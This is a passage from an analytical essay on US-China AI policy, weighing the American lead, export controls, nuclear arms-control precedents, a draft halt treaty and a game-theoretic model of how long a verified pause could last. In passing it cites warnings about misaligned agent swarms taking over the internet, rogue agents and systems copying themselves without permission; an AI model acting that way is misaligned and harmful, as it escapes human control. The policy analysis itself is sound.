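Whether the first premise is true depends on the rule. Suppose a rule bans companies from publishing the weights of any model that can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview. If it applied only to American companies, it would change almost nothing, because they already keep their best models closed and anyone can download GLM-5.3. The argument is strongest for this kind of rule, which would restrict Chinese companies only in a limited way, since they could still build such a model, use it and sell access to it.

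A rule against training models above a certain capability level would immediately reduce the danger of losing control of AI even if it bound only American companies, because they would otherwise reach that level first. It would stop working when Chinese companies reached that level, perhaps eight or nine months after the American companies halted, and by then the United States would also have lost its lead.

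Some rules remain useful after China catches up. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for anyone else. An American laboratory with good evaluators is less likely to have an accident, regardless of how capable Chinese laboratories are.

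| Rule | If it binds only American companies | If it binds Chinese companies too |
|---|---|---|
| No publishing the weights of dangerous models | Changes almost nothing | Delays free access until someone else publishes such a model or a copy leaks |
| No training above a set level | Works for about eight or nine months | Works while both comply and nobody else catches up |
| Outside evaluators in every leading laboratory | Makes American accidents less likely | Makes Chinese accidents less likely as well |

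The distinction between release and development also affects what China might accept. Chris McGuire led US policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit, he says he thinks both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, since a terrorist with a biological weapon could threaten either. He thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept limits that would stop it from closing the gap. So China has more reason to accept limits on release, which are also the rules that most need its participation, although they would burden Chinese companies more than their American rivals.

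Almost any estimate supports the second premise. In January 2026, PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* collected several estimates. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was three to six months behind, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months.

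The exact length of the gap matters less than how long the limit has to last. If China needs nine months to catch up, a two-year limit that binds only American companies would work for little more than a third of its term, and a five-year limit for 15%. Even if China needed 24 months, the five-year limit would work for only 40% of its term.

The third premise is the weakest, and it usually goes unstated. A few months are worth having if software makers use them to repair browsers, or if a laboratory uses them to fix its safeguards. People who defend the premise must have a more lasting purpose in mind, as Amodei does, and he accepts the argument for that purpose. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he acknowledges the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. He also says that slowing AI down worldwide will require cooperation with China.

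Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a lasting limit requires China's participation, not that anyone can secure it. McGuire thinks an agreement that really constrained China would be impossible to verify, and that China probably wouldn't keep it. If he is right, a lasting limit on development is impossible with or without China.

China might also adopt limits of its own. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's refusal to slow down probably reflects its rivalry with Washington and may not last. He says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that China may change its position as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, since Z.ai has already delayed a release over its model's hacking ability. But China would then be acting only after its models had become dangerous.

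### "When you're leading, you don't open it up"

Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead. On September 26, 2026, just after Xi's visit, he told reporters that he would rather not combine US and Chinese work on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. The next day he told Fox News that the lead was "about a year, maybe a year and a half", according to LaPresse's *AI, Trump dines with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

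He has a point about sharing technology. If American and Chinese laboratories pooled their research, China would gain about six months of progress and the United States would gain much less. But most of the agreements under discussion don't involve pooling research. Neither a Chinese promise to withhold dangerous model weights nor a phone call about an escaped AI agent would reveal American methods. Trump's government agreed to a channel for such calls that same week.

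His figure for the lead is roughly two to three times the measured lag, and it weakens his case against slowing down. If the United States were 18 months ahead, it could stop for a year and still be in front. But in mid-September Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). That fear would be more reasonable if the lead were six months.

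Trump could reply that every month of the lead brings money and power, so even a slowdown that kept the United States ahead would give up some of both. He sees little to gain from slowing down. When Fox News asked him about AI agents that had gone rogue, he said "I don't worry about it", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump confirms meeting with Anthropic's Amodei, repeats dismissal of AI fears*. Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China, so the two men disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

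Trump's confidence may nevertheless have helped the diplomacy. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China about AI. A president who thought China was two months behind might have worried that talks would look weak. If Chan is right, politicians' beliefs about the lead matter more for starting talks than researchers' measurements of it, and a president with more accurate figures might be less willing to negotiate. This is one analyst's reading of one president, but it fits what happened in September, when Trump boasted about the lead and approved the incident channel within days.

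### Using a larger lead as bargaining power

McGuire sees three ways to make China negotiate seriously about AI safety. The United States could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope for goodwill. It could wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow. Or it could put China under "maximum pressure", which he recommends. American officials would talk only about safety and refuse to discuss export controls, while the government closed the gaps in those controls. He thinks closing them could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

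He expects this to work because China, if it were far behind and falling further, would see American AI as a serious threat. It would then have a reason to sign an agreement that set even modest limits on American models. It would also be more likely to keep its word, because better American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

McGuire argues that China won't negotiate seriously yet, citing the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls to American technical experts. He infers that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. Chinese officials could answer that the controls were their most important AI problem and that they had no other meeting where they could raise it.

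Anthropic also thinks productive engagement with China is most likely when the United States has a large advantage. It adds that a close race would lead companies in both countries to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends extending the US lead to gain time and strengthen the American negotiating position. It also recommends preparing for cooperation at the same time, for instance by developing technology that lets distrustful countries check each other's compliance.

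This is partly right, because a weaker country has a reason to accept rules that also restrain a stronger one. Pressure also has not driven China away from the talks so far, since Xi promised more cooperation on the same day the rule on rented chips took effect. But China gave up very little by making that promise, so it is poor evidence that pressure can win a major concession.

It is also unclear what the United States would offer. McGuire has ruled out offering chips. His plan does require the United States to accept some limits on its own AI, because a frightened China would be negotiating for those limits. But Trump says the United States won't put the brakes on AI. As long as that is American policy, a larger lead would make China want a deal that Washington isn't offering.

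*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), published in the law and security publication Lawfare, proposes something closer to a real exchange. It argues that China will never agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Washington can then give up that pressure in return for China's signature. If Washington wants to keep the pressure on permanently, China gains much less by signing.

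Timing is another weakness of the strategy. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, the bargaining power will arrive too late to help with that danger. The plan in his November essay avoids this problem by having the United States seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

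Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks how Beijing would see cooperation if Washington wanted its help with safety while restricting its computing power. Chinese state media was harsher. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to exclude China from AI governance. State media would probably have attacked the essay anyway. Lee's question is harder to dismiss, because a Chinese official who favours safety talks would have to answer it at home.

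China can also apply pressure. Under a 2025 truce with Trump, it keeps supplying rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for missiles and many electronic products. Chan notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Maximum US pressure on China could therefore slow American companies too.

The case for building a lead before negotiating is reasonable for a strict limit on development, which China would refuse today anyway. It is much weaker for a rule on publishing dangerous model weights, because Chinese companies may publish several more capable models while Washington builds its lead, and no later agreement can recall them.

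### Would a smaller gap make a deal easier?

Graylin, who puts the gap at only two or three months, thinks that no advantage in software lasts, so the United States should open talks on safety now. He says Washington treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, but he compares it to a stag hunt. Two hunters who work together catch a stag that feeds them both for a month. A hunter who goes after hares alone eats for a week, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Neither has a reason to desert a partner who is certain to stay, so they most need to talk before they set out.

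If American and Chinese models were equally good, one obstacle to a deal would disappear. Both countries could stop on the same day without the United States giving up a lead or China accepting permanent second place, which Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse to do. Petropoulos similarly wanted Britain to treat China as an equal at the 2023 summit, to get it to agree to common rules.

But equality also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose one side secretly keeps developing AI for three months after both have promised to stop. If the two sides started equal, the cheater now has the best AI in the world, whereas a cheater that started 12 months behind is still nine months behind. This is consistent with the race models of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which rivals take the most risk when they know they are close.

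The stag hunt leaves out this temptation, because a hunter who deserts never gets more than a hare. Graylin partly concedes the point, since he thinks the stag hunt fits the commercial competition but a repeated prisoner's dilemma fits national security. In a repeated game, cooperation can last because each side can punish cheating in the next round. That works only if each side notices the cheating, but companies in both countries can keep a finished model secret for months.

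None of these writers recommends helping China catch up for the sake of a deal. McGuire considers the option but rejects it, because the United States would then have to trust a stronger China to keep the agreement and not to use its new abilities against the United States. Even if China's models matched American ones, the two countries would not be equal, because the United States has an advantage in chips. The parity argument is more useful as advice about the terms of an agreement, which is more likely to last if the country that is behind doesn't expect to stay there forever.

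### Reasons to talk at any distance

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked to keep the United States ahead in AI and still wants senior officials from both countries to talk about its risks. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. He warns that terrorists could use AI against either country, military AI could escalate a crisis by accident, automated trading could crash both countries' markets, and a system that pursued its own aims could harm everyone. He doesn't base his case on the size of the gap, and these dangers exist whether China is two months behind or 20.

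China's fear of falling behind is another danger to both countries. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, cited the power of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses on a large scale. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, WYSO reports. A bigger American lead would give him more to worry about. McGuire expects such fear to lead China to negotiate. But a frightened government might instead mistake a stray AI agent for an attack, or sabotage American data centres before it fell too far behind. Nobody has a good answer to Bauschard's question of how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

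The US and China have reason to talk whether the gap is small or large, but the reasons change with its size. Dangerous abilities reach open-weight models sooner when the gap is small, and the country that is behind has more reason to panic when it is large.

Sullivan's experience is also an argument for starting early. Getting China to agree even to the easy promise about human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year of negotiation, about twice the current lag. If negotiations about a new AI ability took as long and began when an American company first had it, Chinese companies would probably have it before the talks ended.

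All of this supports fairly modest measures, such as regular meetings, warnings about accidents and a reliably staffed phone line. It doesn't show that the United States should accept limits on its own models. Someone can agree with everything Sullivan says and still think, as Trump does, that slowing down would be a mistake.

### Do opponents of an agreement use every gap as a reason?

Countries often negotiate with rivals they are trying to beat. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties even though, as McGuire points out, they never helped each other build nuclear weapons. In Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecommunications, calls it contradictory for Amodei to say that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while wanting to restrict its chips and widen the American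 lead. The two aims are compatible, but Xiang has identified a practical difficulty, because China is less likely to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

A more serious complaint is that American opponents of an agreement cite both a large gap and a small one as a reason against it. They argue that the United States has no need to deal with China if it is far behind, and can't risk slowing down if it is close. Trump came near to saying both in September, when he refused to open up because the lead was large and refused to slow down because China might take the lead. Someone who would reach the same conclusion whether the gap was two months or 18 isn't basing it on the gap.

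Trump's position is consistent if technology sharing and slowing down are treated as separate issues. A country with any lead has a reason not to share its technology, and if that lead is shorter than a proposed pause, it also has a reason not to pause alone. This is the most charitable reading of what his administration has done. But these reasons don't justify rejecting agreements that require neither sharing technology nor slowing down, such as a joint rule against publishing dangerous model weights.

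McGuire's position is also consistent because he says what would change his mind. He thinks an eight-month lead is too short for serious bargaining, but that 18 or 24 months would be enough. His position would become suspicious only if the lead reached 24 months and its supporters then asked for 36. That could happen, since Qian found nobody in Washington with a clear answer to how large the lead must be before the US could slow down.

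Another view, which Trump seems to hold, is that winning matters more than any danger the two countries share. Someone who believes this can consistently oppose an agreement whether China is far behind, and so has little to offer, or close, and so must be beaten. But this argument assumes that the shared danger is small, and the size of the gap is not evidence of that.

Supporters of talks can also argue their case whether the gap is small or large. Petropoulos argued for including China because it might soon catch up, while Chan's remark suggests that talks are easier when the United States feels far ahead. These points are compatible only because Petropoulos's is about why the United States needs an agreement and Chan's is about when a president will dare to seek one.

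### What happened with nuclear weapons

Petropoulos compares shutting China out of AI talks to disinviting the Soviets from nuclear arms talks. Nuclear history is a rough test of the rival positions, because the United States started with a monopoly and lost it.

| Date | Event | Position of the follower |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 1946 | The United States proposes the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refuses to support it | The Soviet Union has no bomb |
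| August 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test | Four years behind the United States |
| June and August 1963 | Hotline agreement and Limited Test Ban Treaty | The Soviet Union can destroy American cities but has far fewer warheads |
| October 1964 | First Chinese nuclear test | China is outside the test ban |
| March 1992 | China joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty | China has had the bomb for more than 27 years |

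The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work worldwide under an international authority with the power to inspect, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once these controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and inspections later. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan had no chance of passing the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

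So the largest possible lead did not produce an agreement. McGuire could reply that the Soviet leaders expected to build a bomb soon, with help from spies inside the American project, and that he wants China to lose hope of catching up. But Chinese companies also have good reason to be hopeful. The Americans also misjudged their lead. Shortly before the Soviet test of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Anyone who plans to negotiate later, from a stronger position, is relying on a similar estimate.

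McGuire attributes the 1963 agreements to the Cuban Missile Crisis. He says American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before October 1962, then signed both agreements within about nine months. If he is right, shared fear mattered more than the size of either side's lead. He sensibly rejects this path for AI, since nobody can count on surviving such a crisis. But the earlier talks were more useful than he suggests. Negotiations on a test ban began in 1958, and the United States and Britain proposed a partial ban two months before the crisis. When the leaders wanted a treaty, their negotiators finished it in less than two weeks. That supports Sullivan's advice to start talking before anyone is ready to sign.

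The 1963 agreements on communication and testing are evidence against waiting for equality, since the United States then had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in that category. If AI follows the same pattern, an incident channel is possible at the present gap, but a ceiling on development may have to wait until China has roughly caught up.

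China's part in this history supports both sides of the argument about inclusion. The Soviet Union had promised to help China build a bomb but withdrew in June 1959. China named its first device 596 after that month and exploded it five years later. It called the 1963 test ban a fraud and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. Even so, the treaty achieved most of its purpose. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests before the ban, while China and France, which refused to sign, carried out about 70 after it. A rule that bound only the leading powers worked because they had been doing most of the harm. The same could be true of loss of control over AI, because the leading laboratories are the most likely source of an accident.

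Leaving China out did more harm in the case of proliferation. In the early 1980s, American officials concluded that China was helping Pakistan develop a nuclear weapon. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. It accepted the rules when it already had the weapons they forbid to others, and it joined on the same legal terms as the United States. This fits well with Goldstein and Salib's claim that China won't accept permanent second place.

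### Where the comparison fails

A model is far easier to copy than a bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, it still had to make plutonium or enriched uranium for every weapon, and its success did not give anyone else a bomb. When a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model, people all over the world can download it the same day. The world could tolerate China staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years, but waiting even one year for China to join a rule on dangerous weights could make the rule pointless for every ability of the models that Chinese companies publish in the meantime.

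Nuclear tests were also easy to detect. An American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb within days, but nothing similar reveals that a company has finished training a model. Sullivan adds that inspectors can count missiles much more easily than algorithms, and that civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate. A ban on nuclear tests took almost nothing away from ordinary people, but an AI model that helps an attacker may also help a scientist, so limiting it could hinder useful work.

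The nuclear comparison works better for training, because the chips needed to train a model are scarce and physical, like enriched uranium. Governments can therefore count these chips while a rival is still building a model, but they have almost nothing to count once its weights are public.

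## What could an agreement between unequal powers contain, and how long would it hold?

Counting chips matters most for the most ambitious agreement, a halt in development that each side can verify. The United States and China could first agree on several easier things, most of which would work whether Chinese models were two months behind or 20.

| Possible agreement | What the leader reveals | What the follower gives up | Would a change in the lag break it? |
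|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | That one of its systems has failed, and roughly how | Almost nothing | No |
| Shared testing and safety methods | What it tests for, and some of its safety research | Some secrecy about its own models | No, though a shorter lag could make the leader less generous |
| No publishing of dangerous weights | Which abilities it considers dangerous | Open release of its best models | No, but a release by a third country could |
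| A verified halt | Where its chips are and what they are doing | The chance to catch up | Yes, and so could a change in the follower's computing power |

### Agreements that would survive a change in the lag

Washington and Beijing have a channel for warnings about AI incidents but no definition of an incident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivals could work on such definitions with little risk. The paper considers four dangers of cooperating on safety: speeding up AI everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing secrets, and giving the rival a chance to plant something harmful. Agreeing on which accidents to report, to whom and in how much detail carries little risk of any of these, because it mostly puts in writing what both sides already know.

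The American government would probably make most of the early calls to China, because American companies have the most capable agents. The calls might be embarrassing, but they wouldn't help China build a better model.

Sharing testing methods and safety research needs more care. Bucknall and colleagues rate shared protocols and research on verification as easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains sensitive knowledge about those weapons, and jointly written software could contain a backdoor. Some safety techniques also improve the product. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers to make them behave, which also makes the models more useful. A leader that is only slightly ahead might keep such a technique to itself.

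The leading country could still share methods for protecting model weights from theft or stopping a system from copying itself without permission. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States also benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

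A common rule on open weights would require much more of China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include a US-China standard for open weights, covering risks such as biological weapons, among the steps governments could take now. A breach would be easy to notice, since publishing a model is a public act. Trusting the test that cleared the model for release would be harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running such tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other. They warn that existing chips may not withstand a government determined to break in.

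The rule would work the same way at any lag, provided that companies in other countries followed it too.

### A halt written out as a treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the full text of a halt agreement. The institute thinks that AI far more capable than people could plausibly cause human extinction. An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would join under rules that these two control.

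The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. It bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's V3 model took about three times the permitted amount.

Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

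That two-year training time would shrink, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After four years, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 10^22, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that this ban is controversial but think a limit on computing alone would fail.

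The paper lists the end of the American technological lead among the costs of its proposed agreement, but the rules look harder on China than that suggests. Countries could keep using their existing models, with only modest further training, and nobody could train a new model at frontier scale. This freeze would suit the leader better than a common ceiling would. The draft also restricts research on better chips and chipmaking, which would make it hard for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. In return, China would get an equal veto and a presumption that it may buy AI chips for monitored buildings, so Washington would have to give up much of its export control policy.

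A serious weakness of the inspection rules is that either country could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such inspections need the consent of the whole Executive Council. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the agreement's technical staff collect and by letting each gather its own intelligence. A veto would also look very suspicious, but it would be much less useful than an inspection.

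Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt doesn't exist, but sketch a gradual path towards one. Early steps include a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Later, the two countries would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. The incident channel agreed in 2026 resembles one of the early steps, and giving notice of training runs would be a modest next step.

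### How would each side check the other?

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because making the world's AI chips takes fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to make sure none leave. Servers around the world could also roughly locate a chip by timing its responses to their signals, since a more distant chip takes longer to respond. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

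Larger data centres are harder to hide. Scher and colleagues think that one with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government could try to avoid detection by training one model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, where each site would use only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose such a scheme.

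Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing, because a company could train a new model while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors could ask for a log of the work and rerun samples of it. They could also limit the capacity of the cables between groups of chips, since training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does.

A power meter may be simpler. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to recognise training from power use if a government was trying to disguise it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) is more encouraging, finding that training has a regular rhythm that a meter outside the chips can pick up. The best disguise still escaped detection after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing for the same result. A meter only helps at sites inspectors know about.

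Most of the other methods weren't ready in 2024. Scher and Thiergart expected them to need years of development, though they thought engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in less than two years. Until such devices exist, inspectors would need more physical access, the concession governments will be most reluctant to make.

### When most of the inspecting happens in America

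An agreement between unequal powers could focus its inspections on the side with more AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and an American company working with the US government builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build something far more powerful, and it threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. There is little to monitor in China because it has so little computing power. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

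The story is only an illustration, and an American president would find it very hard to win support for such terms. But any halt would have some of the same imbalance. If the United States has ten times as much computing power, inspectors would have roughly ten times as much to check there. They would search for undeclared chips mainly in China, because smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips there without leaving reliable sales records. The arrangement would also have to change as China acquired more chips, since inspecting only one side would miss more and more of the danger.

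### Why time works against a halt

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. In its plan, they reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. Gan built his model partly to test whether a pause like this could last.

In the model, a joint pause of two years cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 80% in a race to 7%, and a pause of three years cuts it to 2.3%, if both sides comply and the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. If the follower's danger continues after that, the chance is still 79% with a two-year pause.

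Suppose both countries have stopped and the follower secretly starts again. The leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. Its response window is therefore the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause.

The time a follower would need to close the gap by cheating shrinks even while everyone complies. Companies keep adding chips to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A government that starts cheating in the second year therefore has many more chips to use than one that starts on the first day, and closes the same gap sooner. By month 24, the follower would need only 5.74 months. The public gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, so it is a poor guide to how safe the agreement is.

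A fixed inspection standard can therefore go out of date. Inspectors who detect cheating within ten months are fast enough at the start. If the cheating begins after a year, the follower catches up in 8.6 months and the inspectors are too late.

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement, and scores each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other side catches it cheating in time, the race resumes and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected score is then no higher than the 2.5 for complying.

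Monitoring becomes more expensive as the window shrinks, because inspectors need the same 32% chance of detecting a violation in less time. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, the difference in payoff between complying and racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
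| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost of the inspections equals the gain from the agreement at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, each country would rather race than pay for the inspections.

A 32% chance of getting caught is a low standard, since more than two attempts in three would still succeed. Someone who thinks a single secret project could cause a catastrophe will want a much higher chance of detection. By Gan's formula, catching nine attempts in ten would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

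### What moves the date?

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both do the same, verified amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, up from 13% | 8.0 |
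| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it and are willing to pay for more inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring helps even more. It makes the full 36-month pause in the example workable, because after month 31.8 a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

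The result of 18.9 months is probably too optimistic for the United States and China. China's own research should run at about a third of the American speed, based on current estimates of its computing power. That falls between the 27% and 42% rows, so cooperation would last about half a year. Gan's figures suggest it would last roughly a year and a half to two years if monitoring cost half as much. Even that is much shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040*.

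The dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured, including the scores and the cost of monitoring, which Gan chose himself. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a follower who passes the frozen frontier has won something important, and that a leader's cheating would always take 12 months to become decisive. If the time for answering a cheating leader shrinks too, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. But his game leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each country would have future agreements to lose.

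The agreement also needs a believable threat to restart the race. When Gan uses the 80% chance of catastrophe from his main scenario, restarting is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and both countries would then cooperate only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they hardly do it.

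The general argument is more reliable than the dates. If computing power keeps growing while frontier AI does not advance, a secret project will take less and less time. An agreement could prevent this by also limiting the number of chips, which is why Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council cap chip production. But China, which has far fewer chips, would probably demand large concessions in return for such a cap.

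### The smaller the gap, the harder the halt

A shorter lag makes China's participation more necessary, but in Gan's model a rival closer to equal is also harder to police. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That leaves inspectors just over a third of the time to detect a violation, so deterring one takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

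The lag and the difference in computing power can partly substitute for each other. Gan calculates the minimum lag needed for a halt to start if the follower learns nothing from the leader. It is 11.6 months if the follower has the same computing power as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Chip controls could therefore make a halt easier to police even if they left the lag unchanged.

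Gan finds that a halt between countries with equally good models and equal computing power can start only if a cheater needs a long head start to gain a decisive advantage. If a six-month head start is enough, no agreement works at the baseline cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last about a year.

All this supports negotiating while Washington still has a clear lead, though a larger lead may not always be better. In Gan's main example, each country would get half of the control over the future if they raced. If the leader would instead get 60%, the follower gains less from an agreement and more from cheating, and cooperation ends in month 2.9. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may also give the follower less reason to comply. The model doesn't connect these two effects, so it can't show which is stronger.

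### Secrets and hidden projects

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it could expose, though he cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who counts chips may also learn how the building is guarded. The leader has more methods worth stealing, and every leak would help the follower catch up faster. In Gan's model, halving what the follower picks up from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so inspections that leaked secrets would shorten the window they are meant to protect.

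Careful design can limit how much inspections reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A power meter similarly reveals less than an inspector with access to the code. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data away and would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. These limits are sensible at commercial sites but risky at military ones, because a government that wanted to cheat would do it where the checks are lightest.

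Proving that no secret project exists is harder than confirming what a declared building is doing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for *AI 2040*, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, which is little for an industry that spends hundreds of billions a year. But even 1% is a lot of computing power. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 production is equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, which could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in little more than an hour.

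*AI 2040* argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is convincing while the open projects are still advancing, but even a slow covert project can overtake them during a pause.

A large secret project is harder to hide because it needs many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they disappear from public work. Their draft agreement also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They admit that these measures would be less effective against a small team with a new method that needs few chips.

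Even when a violation is proven, the other parties must decide how to respond. In Gan's proposal, the leader simply restarts its own programme. The draft treaty begins with sanctions but allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. It asks countries to agree beforehand not to treat such measured action as aggression. That might work against a small country, but China and the United States are both nuclear powers, and it is hard to believe that either would accept an attack on its own territory because of a clause it had signed.
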